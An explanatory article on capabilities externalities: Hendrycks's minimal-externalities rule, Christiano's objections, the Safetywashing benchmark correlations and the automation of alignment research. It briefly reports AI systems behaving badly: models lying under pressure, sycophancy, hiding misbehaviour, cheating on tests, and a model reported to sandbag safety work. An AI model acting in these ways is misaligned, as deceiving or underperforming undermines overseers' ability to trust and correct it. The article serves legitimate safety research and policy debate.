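# Capabilities externalities: when AI safety research speeds up AI capabilities

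## What the term means, and the case for avoiding capability gains

A capabilities externality is an increase in an AI system's general capabilities that occurs as a side effect of safety research. The increase may come before anyone knows how to control the more capable system. The term "externality" is used in economics for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as factory smoke that reaches the neighbours.

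Truthfulness research is a simple example. Suppose a team wants a chatbot to stop telling people false things, so it trains the chatbot until it gets more answers right on a test, and reports a gain in safety. The chatbot may do better because it no longer asserts things it has no grounds for, or because it knows more chemistry, law and history than before. The test score could be the same in both cases, but in the second, people can also use the chatbot's added knowledge for other purposes, including harmful ones.

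Since 2022, safety researchers have disagreed about how much they should worry that their work advances capabilities. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher and co-founder of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has urged them to avoid such gains. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), thinks the gains are usually small and worth accepting. RLHF, one of the most disputed methods, trains a model toward outputs that people rate highly. Researchers also disagree about interpretability, which studies what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs.

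The underlying idea is twenty years older than the term. In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people can rarely stop a technology for good, but can affect the order in which technologies arrive. He called his advice differential technological development: slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. For instance, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many powers had such weapons. Applied to AI, the advice sets a relative standard called differential progress, which means advancing safety more than it would have advanced anyway as AI became more capable. A safety method that also advances capabilities may leave the order of arrival unchanged.

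### The 2022 definition

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) applied this to individual research papers. They wrote for machine learning researchers who want to judge how their own work affects existential risk, the risk of something that permanently curtails humanity's potential.

They use "general capabilities" to mean such things as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. They specify "typical" because, by the no free lunch theorem, no learning method beats any other when averaged over all mathematically possible tasks. "General" therefore has to mean useful across the tasks people care about. A longer list in their appendix includes prediction, classification, efficiency, data compression, planning, optimization and research, as well as helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions. RLHF trains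 for almost exactly those last two, so anyone who accepts the list has already agreed that part of what RLHF does is a capability gain.

Hendrycks and Mazeika think the effect on safety is mixed when safety research makes models more intelligent. A system that understands the world better can foresee the damage its actions might do, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it. A system that plans further ahead may avoid irreversible steps, but it can also pursue harder goals. In a similar example from the textbook section *Safety and General Capabilities*, more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful answers but may also be better at deceiving people. Hendrycks and Mazeika draw on an old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. A person can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind, and they expect the same of machines.

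Capabilities research often improves safety scores unintentionally. Researchers developed pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general body of data, to improve accuracy, but it also made models more robust. A rising safety score is therefore weak evidence that safety researchers have achieved anything, because the score might have risen without their work.

Their central figure compares three models. Models B and C both score higher than Model A on a safety metric. B has no more general capability than A, but C does. The researchers who built B and C could publish the same headline result, but nobody can tell from C's result whether overall risk has fallen, because the added capability might help or harm. The gap in capabilities between A and C is the capabilities externality.

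To tell B from C, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend a test in two steps:

1. Measure how far the method improves its safety metric, for example accuracy under attack.
2. Measure what the method does to things that go along with general capabilities, for example the score in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers long used as the standard test of image recognition.

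The test requires few resources, and any laboratory can run it. But it covers only how the method affects the model being tested. Neither step can show whether someone else will later use the idea to build a stronger system.

### Anomaly detection with numbers

Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the test to anomaly detection, the task of flagging inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. Today such an input might be a photograph of an unknown object. They hope that similar tools could one day flag an AI system that has begun to behave in new and unwelcome ways.

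A detector gives each input a score for strangeness. The usual measure of how well it does so is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies that the detector catches against the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for raising an alarm moves from strict to lax. The area under it has a handy meaning. Pick one anomalous input and one ordinary input at random; the AUROC is the probability that the detector gives the anomalous one the higher score:

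AUROC = P(score of anomalous input > score of ordinary input)

A detector that guesses gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

Among ordinary image classifiers, anomaly detection, measured by AUROC, improves linearly with ImageNet accuracy. A researcher could therefore improve this safety measure by training a better classifier, which the rest of the field was already doing. But if the line continued to 100% accuracy, it would reach only about 88% AUROC. Given pairs of one ordinary and one anomalous picture, a classifier that never mislabelled a photograph would still rate the ordinary picture as more anomalous in roughly 12 of every 100. Further progress requires a method that improves anomaly detection at a given level of accuracy.

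In symbols, let *m* be the slope of the line, Δ*c* a method's gain in accuracy and Δ*s* its gain in AUROC. Ordinary progress in capabilities gives Δ*s* = *m*Δ*c*. A method makes differential progress if Δ*s* is greater than *m*Δ*c*, and has no measurable externality if Δ*c* is about zero.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich published one such method, Outlier Exposure, in 2018. They showed a detector a wide range of real outliers during training, and it became much better at spotting kinds of anomaly it had never seen. Other methods get a better warning signal from the classifier without changing it.

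The 88% figure is an extrapolation that assumes the trend stays linear up to an accuracy no classifier has reached. The argument holds without the exact figure as long as one measure can change without the other, and Outlier Exposure shows that it can. A more serious limit is that image recognition is an easy case, because it has one accepted measure of capability. Language models have no agreed measure, though a 2024 benchmark study has since tried to build one.

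### Taking truthfulness apart

Hendrycks and Mazeika try to break up safety goals that seem inseparable from capabilities. They say truthfulness, for example, consists of accuracy, calibration and honesty. Accuracy is having correct beliefs. Calibration is expressing beliefs with the right degree of confidence, so that about 70% of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right. Honesty is reporting what the model actually believes. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and hopes to hear 1930, but the bridge opened in a different year. A model that has the wrong year and sincerely reports it is being honest, though its belief is inaccurate. If the model has the right year but says 1930 to please the user, it is being dishonest despite its accurate belief.

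On this account, accuracy is a capability, while calibration and honesty are safety goals, so researchers who want a clear gain in safety should work on those two. Hendrycks has warned that the broader goal is dangerous because a model trained to seek truth as hard as possible would be a general research bot, and people would probably use it for capabilities research.

Hendrycks says in the fifth post of *Pragmatic AI Safety*, his 2022 series with Thomas Woodside, that he chose honesty over truthfulness as a research goal to avoid capabilities externalities. He admits that honesty research could still have them, because a good lie detector might bring out knowledge that a model has but doesn't normally use, and someone could then use that knowledge to improve the model's performance.

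Later evidence supports the split between honesty and accuracy. In March 2025 Richard Ren and colleagues released MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's statements under pressure to lie with what it otherwise treats as true. According to their abstract in the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Safety Research*, larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and most leading models lied readily under pressure even though they scored well on truthfulness tests. Ren and colleagues also improved honesty with simple interventions on models' internal representations. These results show that gains in capability have not automatically brought honesty, but they don't prove that every method for raising honesty leaves capabilities unchanged.

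Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the same reasoning to human preferences. Companies had long used people's choices to improve search, advertising and translation, and by 2022 researchers were training language models on people's ratings of summaries, answers and code. People prefer smarter models, so a model that learns to please its raters will tend to become more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer that researchers model lasting human values, such as friendship, knowledge and pleasure, along with the factors that moral theories weigh. Even then, Hendrycks thinks researchers who want a model to judge actions by their consequences should rely on the model's existing understanding of the world rather than build a better predictor.

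The substitute would not do everything RLHF does. Developers turned to RLHF partly because they wanted chatbots to do things like summarize a report in the way the user asked, and training a chatbot with a model of friendship won't achieve that.

### The rule and its reasons

Hendrycks and Mazeika offer two standards. The looser one is that safety work should improve the balance between safety and capabilities, which they loosely call the safety-capabilities ratio. A method can meet this standard even if it adds to capabilities, as long as it improves safety more than would have happened by default. For researchers who want to be more careful, they recommend avoiding general capabilities externalities altogether. Under this stricter standard, the minimal-externalities rule, researchers choose work that leaves general capabilities roughly unchanged and take measurements to confirm that it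 does.

Hendrycks argued in January 2023 against aiming directly at the ratio, even if the ratio is what matters. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he drew on the ethical distinction between a criterion of rightness, which determines what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which people use to choose what to do. Someone may believe that the right act is always the one with the best consequences and still keep promises as a matter of policy, because people who weigh the consequences each time too easily find reasons to break them.

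Hendrycks judges research by whether it improves the ratio of safety to capabilities, and the rule he proposes for achieving this is to keep capabilities externalities minimal. Researchers who judge case by case are uncertain about the effects of their work, and large incentives to build stronger models, competition with one another, and motivated reasoning all push them toward going ahead. He thinks a strict rule matters even more if the field is to grow, because a large field can't rely on every researcher's good judgement. His example was InstructGPT, an RLHF model from OpenAI that he blamed for speeding up the arrival of ChatGPT. Christiano disputed both the example and the size of the effect.

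Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that a rule this strict doesn't rule out most useful work. They say that many important safety problems can be studied with existing models, and that few people work on them. Hendrycks's list in the LessWrong thread includes resistance to adversarial attack, anomaly detection, transparency and trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model). A great many researchers already work on general capabilities, so one more person adds little there but might add a lot to a field of a dozen.

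Some researchers object that they need more capable models before they can study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that these researchers can let the rest of the community build those models and then use them. That is a good answer for a university group, but it's less help to a safety team inside a leading AI company, because the team's own employer is one of the organizations building those models.

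They are equally unpersuaded by the argument that the best-intentioned developers should race ahead of everyone else. They doubt that anyone can reliably keep a large lead, and think that even if someone could, the money spent on racing might reduce more risk if it went to safety research.

The rule covers general capabilities but not commercial value. Safer products sell better, so almost any success in safety could speed up AI a little. Hendrycks accepts this but considers the effect very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. He says the same worry would count against even talking about the dangers of AI, since that also draws attention and investment to it.

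He also thinks experimental results can change which fields count as safety research. Adversarial robustness counts because work on it tends to lower ImageNet accuracy or leave it unchanged. If it ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, he expects that many capabilities researchers would take it up, and he thinks safety researchers should then move to something else.

Those who argue for avoiding capability gains do not treat this as an absolute rule. They accept that a capability gain could be worth a differential gain in safety, and that the case for accepting such gains would grow if safety work could no longer advance without them. In 2022 they saw no sign of this happening. They thought it was neither careful nor necessary to spend years on general capabilities in order to start on a safety problem.

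Hendrycks and Mazeika call a "safety vs. capabilities" framing counterproductive, and say that humanity will eventually need greater capabilities to reach its potential. They suggest a division of labour in which capabilities researchers focus on the benefits of AI and safety researchers focus on rare disasters, much as security engineers and other software engineers work on the same product with different concerns.

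### The rule in practice

To help researchers apply these ideas, Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the X-Risk Sheet, a fifteen-item questionnaire that authors can attach to a paper. Six of the items concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Authors explain how the work improves safety more than capabilities, then name a way it could hasten general capabilities or existential risks. They also tick boxes, including one for work that helps with anything on the long list of general capabilities.

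One of the filled-in examples covers adversarial training, which hardens a model by attacking it during training. The method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training much more expensive, so the sheet lists it as clearly improving the balance between safety and capabilities. The sheet also cites other researchers' finding that adversarial training improves the overall performance of language models. According to the sheet, the method's drawbacks keep most developers from using it, which is why the rule aims to leave capabilities unchanged rather than reduce them.

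Another sheet covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues annotated to test whether AI agents behave morally. To run their experiments in reasonable time, the team modified a popular software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. They acknowledge in the sheet that this "contributes to general capabilities research", but they leave the box for capabilities unticked, arguing that the change was a minor part of the work and that other tools already gave similar speed. They are probably right, but the strict rule was meant to replace case-by-case judgements like this one, made by the people with most reason to want that answer.

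In February 2023, the US National Science Foundation adopted something close to the rule when it offered $20 million for research on safe machine learning, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) excludes proposals that increase safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard measures, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. The forum announcement, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, described this as putting research with high capabilities externalities out of scope, but the exclusion is narrower than that. A project that improved safety by some other route could still qualify, even if it also gave capabilities researchers a useful tool.

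The Center for AI Safety has adopted the rule as policy. According to its website in 2026, the center does not pursue research that "improves safety as a result of improving a model's underlying general capabilities". This policy, too, covers only safety gains that come from capability gains. The center also publishes tests of capability, including Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much remote work AI can do. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and spur large efforts to reach them. They were writing about safety benchmarks, but it's hard to see why capability benchmarks would work differently.

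## The case for accepting some capability gains

Paul Christiano thinks the minimal-externalities rule would reduce safety overall. He argued this in the same LessWrong comment thread where Hendrycks defended the rule, below an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Machine learning researchers make much of their progress by solving problems that already exist, and Christiano expects safety researchers to do the same. Businesses hold back from using AI when it is unreliable or confidently states falsehoods, so a researcher who makes systems more robust or more honest also makes them easier to sell, which Christiano counts as a capabilities externality. He argues that avoiding all such effects would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety while delaying capabilities only slightly, and he thinks the loss far outweighs the benefit.

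Hendrycks replied that a gain in commercial value is not a gain in general capabilities. If so, the rule forbids much less than Christiano thought, and it allows most work on honesty and robustness, though not RLHF. The two therefore disagree less about robustness than it first appears, and most about methods that train a model to be useful.

### Putting a price on acceleration

Christiano proposed judging a project by subtraction:

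value = safety progress − *X* × acceleration

Here *X* is the number of units of safety progress needed to make up for one unit of acceleration. He defined the units so that one of each takes a similar amount of labour to discover.

He compared two projects. One yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, so it is worth 10 − *X*. The other yields 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, so it is worth 1. The first is better whenever *X* is below 9. If *X* is 3, for example, the first project is worth 7. If *X* is 12, it does net harm.

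Someone who ranked projects by the ratio of safety to capabilities would choose the second project instead. The first scores 10, but the second adds no capabilities, so its ratio is infinite. The second would rank higher even if the first offered a thousand units of safety.

This is a good objection to a literal ratio, but Hendrycks and Mazeika used the word "ratio" loosely. Their test for differential progress is also a subtraction, Δ*s* − *m*Δ*c*, where *m*, the slope of the trend, replaces *X*. Researchers can measure *m*, whereas *X* depends on how much harm they think faster progress does.

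A rough way to estimate *X* is to ask what people would have done with the lost time. If safety researchers together speed up AI by 1%, everyone has about 1% less time at each level of capability. The safety field then loses about 1% of the work it would have done, and governments lose about 1% of their time to prepare. On these assumptions, a rule that prevented the speed-up would not be worthwhile if it reduced the field's useful work by much more than 1%. Steering everyone away from RLHF could easily do that, so Christiano's case is strong if the speed-up is really that small.

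### Is the speed-up under 1%?

Christiano estimated that if 10% of researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He reasoned that even 10% more people working on capabilities would add only about 3%, since researchers crowd into the same problems and progress depends heavily on computing power. Safety researchers would add less because they aren't trying to speed up progress. He called this a rough argument and told people to look at the facts of each case.

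Getting from 3% to under 1% requires assuming that the average safety researcher adds less than about a third as much to capabilities as a full-time capabilities researcher. That seems easy to believe of someone who studies anomaly detection, but it is much less obvious for a team that trains chatbots to follow instructions. The estimate covers a whole field, so it doesn't show that any particular project adds little to capabilities.

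The 1% estimate also treats researchers as interchangeable. Another participant in the thread objected that some of the most valuable ideas in AI come from safety people, such as Christiano's early work on human feedback. Christiano answered that clever ideas matter less than people think, and that the field has long favoured them over spending money on larger models. Where safety-minded people did accelerate AI, he thinks they did so almost entirely by correcting this mistake sooner, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. He doesn't count that as a side effect of safety research, because the people involved deliberately pursued a large capability advance. That is correct by definition, but the estimate therefore leaves out what he considers the main way that people worried about safety sped up AI.

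The estimate also leaves out investment. Hendrycks blamed InstructGPT for the early arrival of ChatGPT, which he thought had made Google compete harder and drawn billions of dollars into AI. Christiano blamed the way OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research with almost no publicity, although it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. Christiano wanted critics to object to companies generating hype, not to the research that makes products viable. Separating the two works only if someone can restrain the company, and the safety researchers who work there often can't.

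Others thought Christiano's whole approach was too permissive. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes that a capability advance matters little if others would soon have made it, and argues that plausible arguments alone don't justify advancing capabilities. Hendrycks's worry about self-serving estimates also applies to Christiano, who was judging a field that includes his own work on RLHF. But Christiano fairly complained that he had seen no reasonable rough calculation from the safety community that supported so much emphasis on externalities. A rule for a whole field also needs such a calculation, because it keeps many people from doing useful work.

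### Does safety need stronger models?

Altman defended capability gains on much broader grounds. He said in the interview that "progress on capabilities is also what has let us make the systems safer", and that the reverse was true too.

Christiano rejected most of this. He worries most about AI systems that try to cause harm, and for that danger what matters is how safe a system is at a given level of capability. Smarter systems may understand better that people don't want to be killed, but weak systems were never going to kill everyone, so reaching the smarter ones sooner gains nothing. He accepted that a smarter AI is less likely to crash a car or start a war through a misunderstanding, but he considered such accidents a small part of the potential harm from OpenAI's research.

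A narrower argument is that safety researchers need frontier models to study. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several versions. One is that safety work may be most useful just before someone builds a dangerous system, so the best plan might be to get as close as possible to that point and then stop. Another is that people may learn things from capabilities work that they need for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

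Christiano was closer to Hendrycks on this question. He advised against scaling up faster to study safety problems sooner, and found OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments for doing so unpersuasive. Someone who scales up on purpose causes far more acceleration than someone whose safety method happens to be useful. Researchers can also do this work later, because much of its apparent value comes from easy discoveries that people could make just as well once the larger models exist. But a researcher who avoids capabilities externalities indefinitely never makes those discoveries.

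Developers have continued to combine safety and capabilities research. In its registration statement, quoted by Gan (2026) in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab", gives priority to frontier research, and says it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep pace. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) writes that AI companies' main alignment strategy is now to have AI systems speed up safety research. This strategy gives developers a better reason to want capable models than Altman gave in 2023, because a weak model can't do the research. But it doesn't show that a company must be first to build the model, or that building it sooner leaves more time to use it.

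### Restraint instead of choosing topics carefully

Some critics accept that successful safety work makes AI easier to sell, but worry that this speeds up the deployment of dangerous systems. If a household robot occasionally injured a child, nobody would buy it. Once safety researchers fixed the failures that appear in ordinary use, the company would sell the robot and build a stronger version, which would have a danger that nobody had noticed. The researchers would have hastened deployment even though they followed the minimal-externalities rule and added nothing to the robot's general capabilities.

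People who share this worry disagree about which research to give up. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who asked people to stop advancing capabilities but exempted those who do so as "a mournful negative externality to alignment research". The post also describes a stricter view that people should hold back alignment work too.

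Defenders of safety research reply that more than ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, so even if all the safety researchers switched to capabilities work, they would speed it up by less than 10%. If they stopped publishing, though, safety research might move half as fast. Companies would also fix the robot's visible failures themselves, since those failures cost them sales. The critics' argument is strongest where outside researchers supply something that a company needs and wouldn't have found alone.

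People worried about losing time can also try to gain it directly. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes safety progress (the ability to develop new capabilities safely) from capability restraint (the ability to hold back development when safety requires it). Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks a large coalition of countries could use controls on computing power to prevent potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years. By comparison, if such AI were ten years away, a 1% speed-up would bring it about five weeks closer.

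Safe superintelligence might prevent many deaths and other catastrophes, so delaying it has a downside. Carlsmith puts an individual's background risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He expects the first few years of delay to achieve at least that yearly reduction.

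Restraint is also hard to maintain. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. Secret research on algorithms would be much harder to detect than large data centres. Carlsmith also worries that an international regime could concentrate power dangerously, or give up a lead to authoritarian countries.

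Carlsmith rejects the view that safety researchers should abandon technical work and promote restraint alone. He wants people to use the time gained from a pause for alignment research with actual AI systems. Some advocates of a pause would forbid even this research because they fear it might lead to capability breakthroughs. He thinks a pause probably won't last long enough for the alternatives, such as enhancing human intelligence first. Restraint can make capabilities externalities less urgent, but whoever designs a pause still has to decide which research to allow.

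### When AI systems do the research

Christiano's estimate assumed that people do the research. Someone who spends the day on safety isn't spending it on capabilities. But if an AI system can design experiments, write training code and interpret results, its owner can run many copies of it and switch them between safety and capabilities research.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (April 2025) described alignment research and capabilities research as "importantly tied together". A developer who wants to automate either one has to stop models from cheating on tests and from telling people what they want to hear. Both also need scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people check work they can't easily check alone. Progress on these problems for safety therefore also removes obstacles to automating capabilities research. Carlsmith acknowledged that this might worry people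 concerned about capabilities externalities, but he also took comfort from it, because companies have strong economic reasons to solve these problems and the safety field won't have to do it all alone.

How reassuring this is depends on which research speeds up first. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. People can score some of it with a simple metric, such as how well a model predicts text. Some resembles ordinary science, where people judge experiments and their interpretation. People can evaluate conceptual research, such as arguing that a safety plan would work on systems nobody has built, only by thinking and arguing about it. Capabilities researchers have plenty of simple metrics, while alignment depends more on conceptual work.

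Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that researchers also cannot test an alignment method by releasing a misaligned superintelligence and correcting it after the catastrophe. In safety's favour, a comment on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI* suggests that future capabilities researchers will have to improve models on tasks lasting months, which makes experiments slow, while much alignment research could still use tasks lasting minutes or hours.

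Errors in automated safety research might also hasten deployment. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if they aren't trying to sabotage anything. If people failed to notice systematic errors in the agents' work, a developer might rely on it and release a misaligned system.

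Chan and colleagues want companies to track whether automation helps safety or capabilities more. Companies could compare AI systems' progress on safety research tasks with their progress on capabilities research tasks, or check whether AI raises productivity as much on safety teams as on the teams that train new models. Most current tests of AI research ability cover software engineering, so developers lack much of the data they need.

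frmsaul wants a large benchmark for safety research that companies would compete to top. It would include tasks with easily checked scores, such as finding hidden flaws in a model or resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Companies could also use it to notice when a model deliberately underperforms on safety work, as OpenAI reported of GPT-6 Astra. A footnote concedes that safety breakthroughs can accelerate capabilities, but says the effect would probably be small beside the benefits because so much talent and money already goes into capabilities.

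This applies Christiano's argument to machines, where it is weaker. frmsaul's list of suitable tasks includes training small models and reinforcement learning from sparse reward, in which a model gets feedback only rarely. A model good at these tasks would also be good at capabilities research. If the company then gave most of its computing power to capabilities, a benchmark for safety research could speed up capabilities more than safety.

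### Spillover in a model of computing power

Gan models this division for a single AI company that splits its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the starting scenario, they receive 50%, 5% and 45%, and the company takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top experts. Gan assumes a 75% chance of losing control of AI along the way in this scenario. In the model, a regulator can move computing power into safety research, within limits on the delay and on how much service customers lose.

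In the basic version, safety research does nothing for capabilities. Gan then adds spillover by counting each unit of safety computing power as 0.2 of a unit of capabilities research. The speed of capabilities research, relative to the starting scenario, becomes

√[(*x* + 0.2*s*) / (*x*₀ + 0.2*s*₀)]

where *x* and *s* are the shares for capabilities and safety, and *x*₀ and *s*₀ are their starting values. The square root reflects diminishing returns to computing power. Suppose the regulator raises safety from 5% to 14.5% at customers' expense and leaves capabilities research at 50%. Without spillover, capabilities advance at the same speed as before. With it, the formula gives √(0.529/0.51), or about 1.018. Research goes 1.8% faster, and the company finishes its 18 months about six days early.

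Spillover does little direct harm, raising the chance of catastrophe under that allocation from 58.1% to 58.7%. But a regulator who knew about the spillover could reduce the risk to about 53%. Because safety research also advances capabilities, customers get better models sooner and lose less service overall, and the regulator can use the slack to fund more safety. A regulator who has to commit to fixed shares in advance can't count on that slack. The extra risk from not knowing, compared with the best informed choice, is at most 0.28 percentage points in the cases Gan tested without spillover, but with spillover it reaches 5.9 points at the main budget for lost services.

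So in this model, spillover is a reason to fund more safety research, much as Christiano would expect. The result depends on some generous assumptions. Gan chose the 0.2 figure for illustration, and in the basic version the danger ends when the company finishes. The model also has only one company and represents its rivals as a deadline, so no competitor can learn from its safety research or race harder because of it. Hendrycks's complaint about InstructGPT was that it led Google to race harder.

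## Whether safety gains can be told apart from capability gains

The minimal-externalities rule only helps if researchers can tell a safety gain from a capability gain. For anomaly detection, they could plot the safety measure against ImageNet accuracy, but language models had no accepted equivalent. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), a team that included Hendrycks and Mazeika, built one in *Safetywashing* and compared the field's best-known safety tests with it. They found that many popular tests make it easy to present an advance in capabilities as an advance in safety, which they call safetywashing.

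### A capabilities score for language models

They studied 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to answer users. They analysed the two groups separately, in three steps:

1. Score every model on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover such things as general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. Combine the 12 scores into one. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum on which the models differ most. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models.
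3. Rank the models by this number and by each safety test, and calculate how closely the two rankings match. The result is the test's capabilities correlation.

For the last step they used Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models with no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of the models differ by one place between the two rankings, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed rankings give −100%.

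For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, and they count anything below 40% as low. A closer comparison is each capability benchmark's correlation with the combined score, which ranges from 61.5% to 89.7% for chat models. These correlations are slightly inflated because each benchmark is part of the score.

The main results for chat models, with every test scored so that higher means safer, were:

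| Test | What it measures | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models | 62.1% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
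| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| ANLI | Reading puzzles chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing despite a trick prompt | −31.4% |
| GCG | Refusing despite a computer-generated attack | −28.4% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

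They counted around half of the safety tests as closely tied to capabilities. The two preference tests matter most for the argument about RLHF, because they measure what RLHF trains a model to do. A developer could rise in either ranking by training a larger model. The tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks were separable from capabilities, and so was one measure of calibration.

Calibration shows how much depends on the choice of metric. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a model's predicted probabilities and what turned out to be true, had a 95.5% correlation with chat models' accuracy. Another measure, root-mean-square calibration error, had only 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier score adds two things together. In a simplified version, with confidence *c* and actual accuracy *p*, it is the average of

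(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term concerns calibration. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence scores 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. One that is right 95% of the time but always reports 85% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.058. Lower is better, so the second model has the better score despite being worse calibrated.

Ethics tests also gave mixed results, with more capable models better at recognising moral considerations but more sycophantic. The method used by Hendrycks's team counted against ETHICS, a safety benchmark he had helped create.

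The result for dangerous knowledge is harder to count as evidence that safety gains can be separated from capability gains. A correlation with capabilities of −87.5% is as strong as one of +87.5%, and a developer could improve the score by training a less capable model. But the negative correlation shows that making models larger won't fix the problem by itself.

### What the correlations leave open

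A correlation across released models doesn't measure how one safety method affects capabilities. If a technique raised every model's truthfulness score by ten points without changing capabilities, safety would clearly improve, but the models' ranking and the correlation would stay the same. In the anomaly-detection example, a method's differential progress is how far it lifts a model above the trend line. The correlation doesn't measure this because it describes how closely models follow the line.

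Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may be a fair way to compare calibration methods on one fixed model, but they doubt that researchers will keep holding the model fixed once a test becomes popular. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed metrics that controlled for capability in earlier work on image corruption, and later researchers drifted away from them. A test designed to separate safety from capability is less vulnerable to such drift.

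When the study came out, critics also noted that newer models tend to have had both more computing power and more safety training, so a high correlation could partly reflect successful safety work. Conversely, if developers began removing weapons knowledge from their strongest models, the WMDP correlation might turn positive even though the test hadn't changed. One author agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on which models are sampled. The sample was also less varied than it looks, since eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen1.5.

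A low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a safety test good either, since random numbers would have a correlation of about zero. A less obvious case comes from *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which examined R-Judge, a test in which models read records of what an AI agent did and say whether it was unsafe. One possible score is the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless. This score had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but a program that called every record harmless would get full marks.

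Wang and colleagues' figure of 0.16 also shows the risk of relying on small samples. It was 0.85 for the first nine models they tested and fell as they increased the number to 20.

### Results from newer models

Later studies mostly support the split between what models know and how they behave, most clearly for honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. The benchmark did not count evasive answers as lies, so a model could score well on honesty by avoiding the question.

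*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined AI agents are to behave dangerously, also reports only a weak correlation between models' Chatbot Arena ratings and their safety. The Center for AI Safety found a similar mismatch when it ranked leading models on six tests of risky behaviour. Gemini 3 Pro came first on capabilities and ninth on safety, while Claude Opus 4.5 came second on capabilities and first on safety (*AI Safety Newsletter #66*). But the six tests included MASK, MACHIAVELLI and a measure of overconfidence, the kinds of test that earlier work had already found separable from capabilities.

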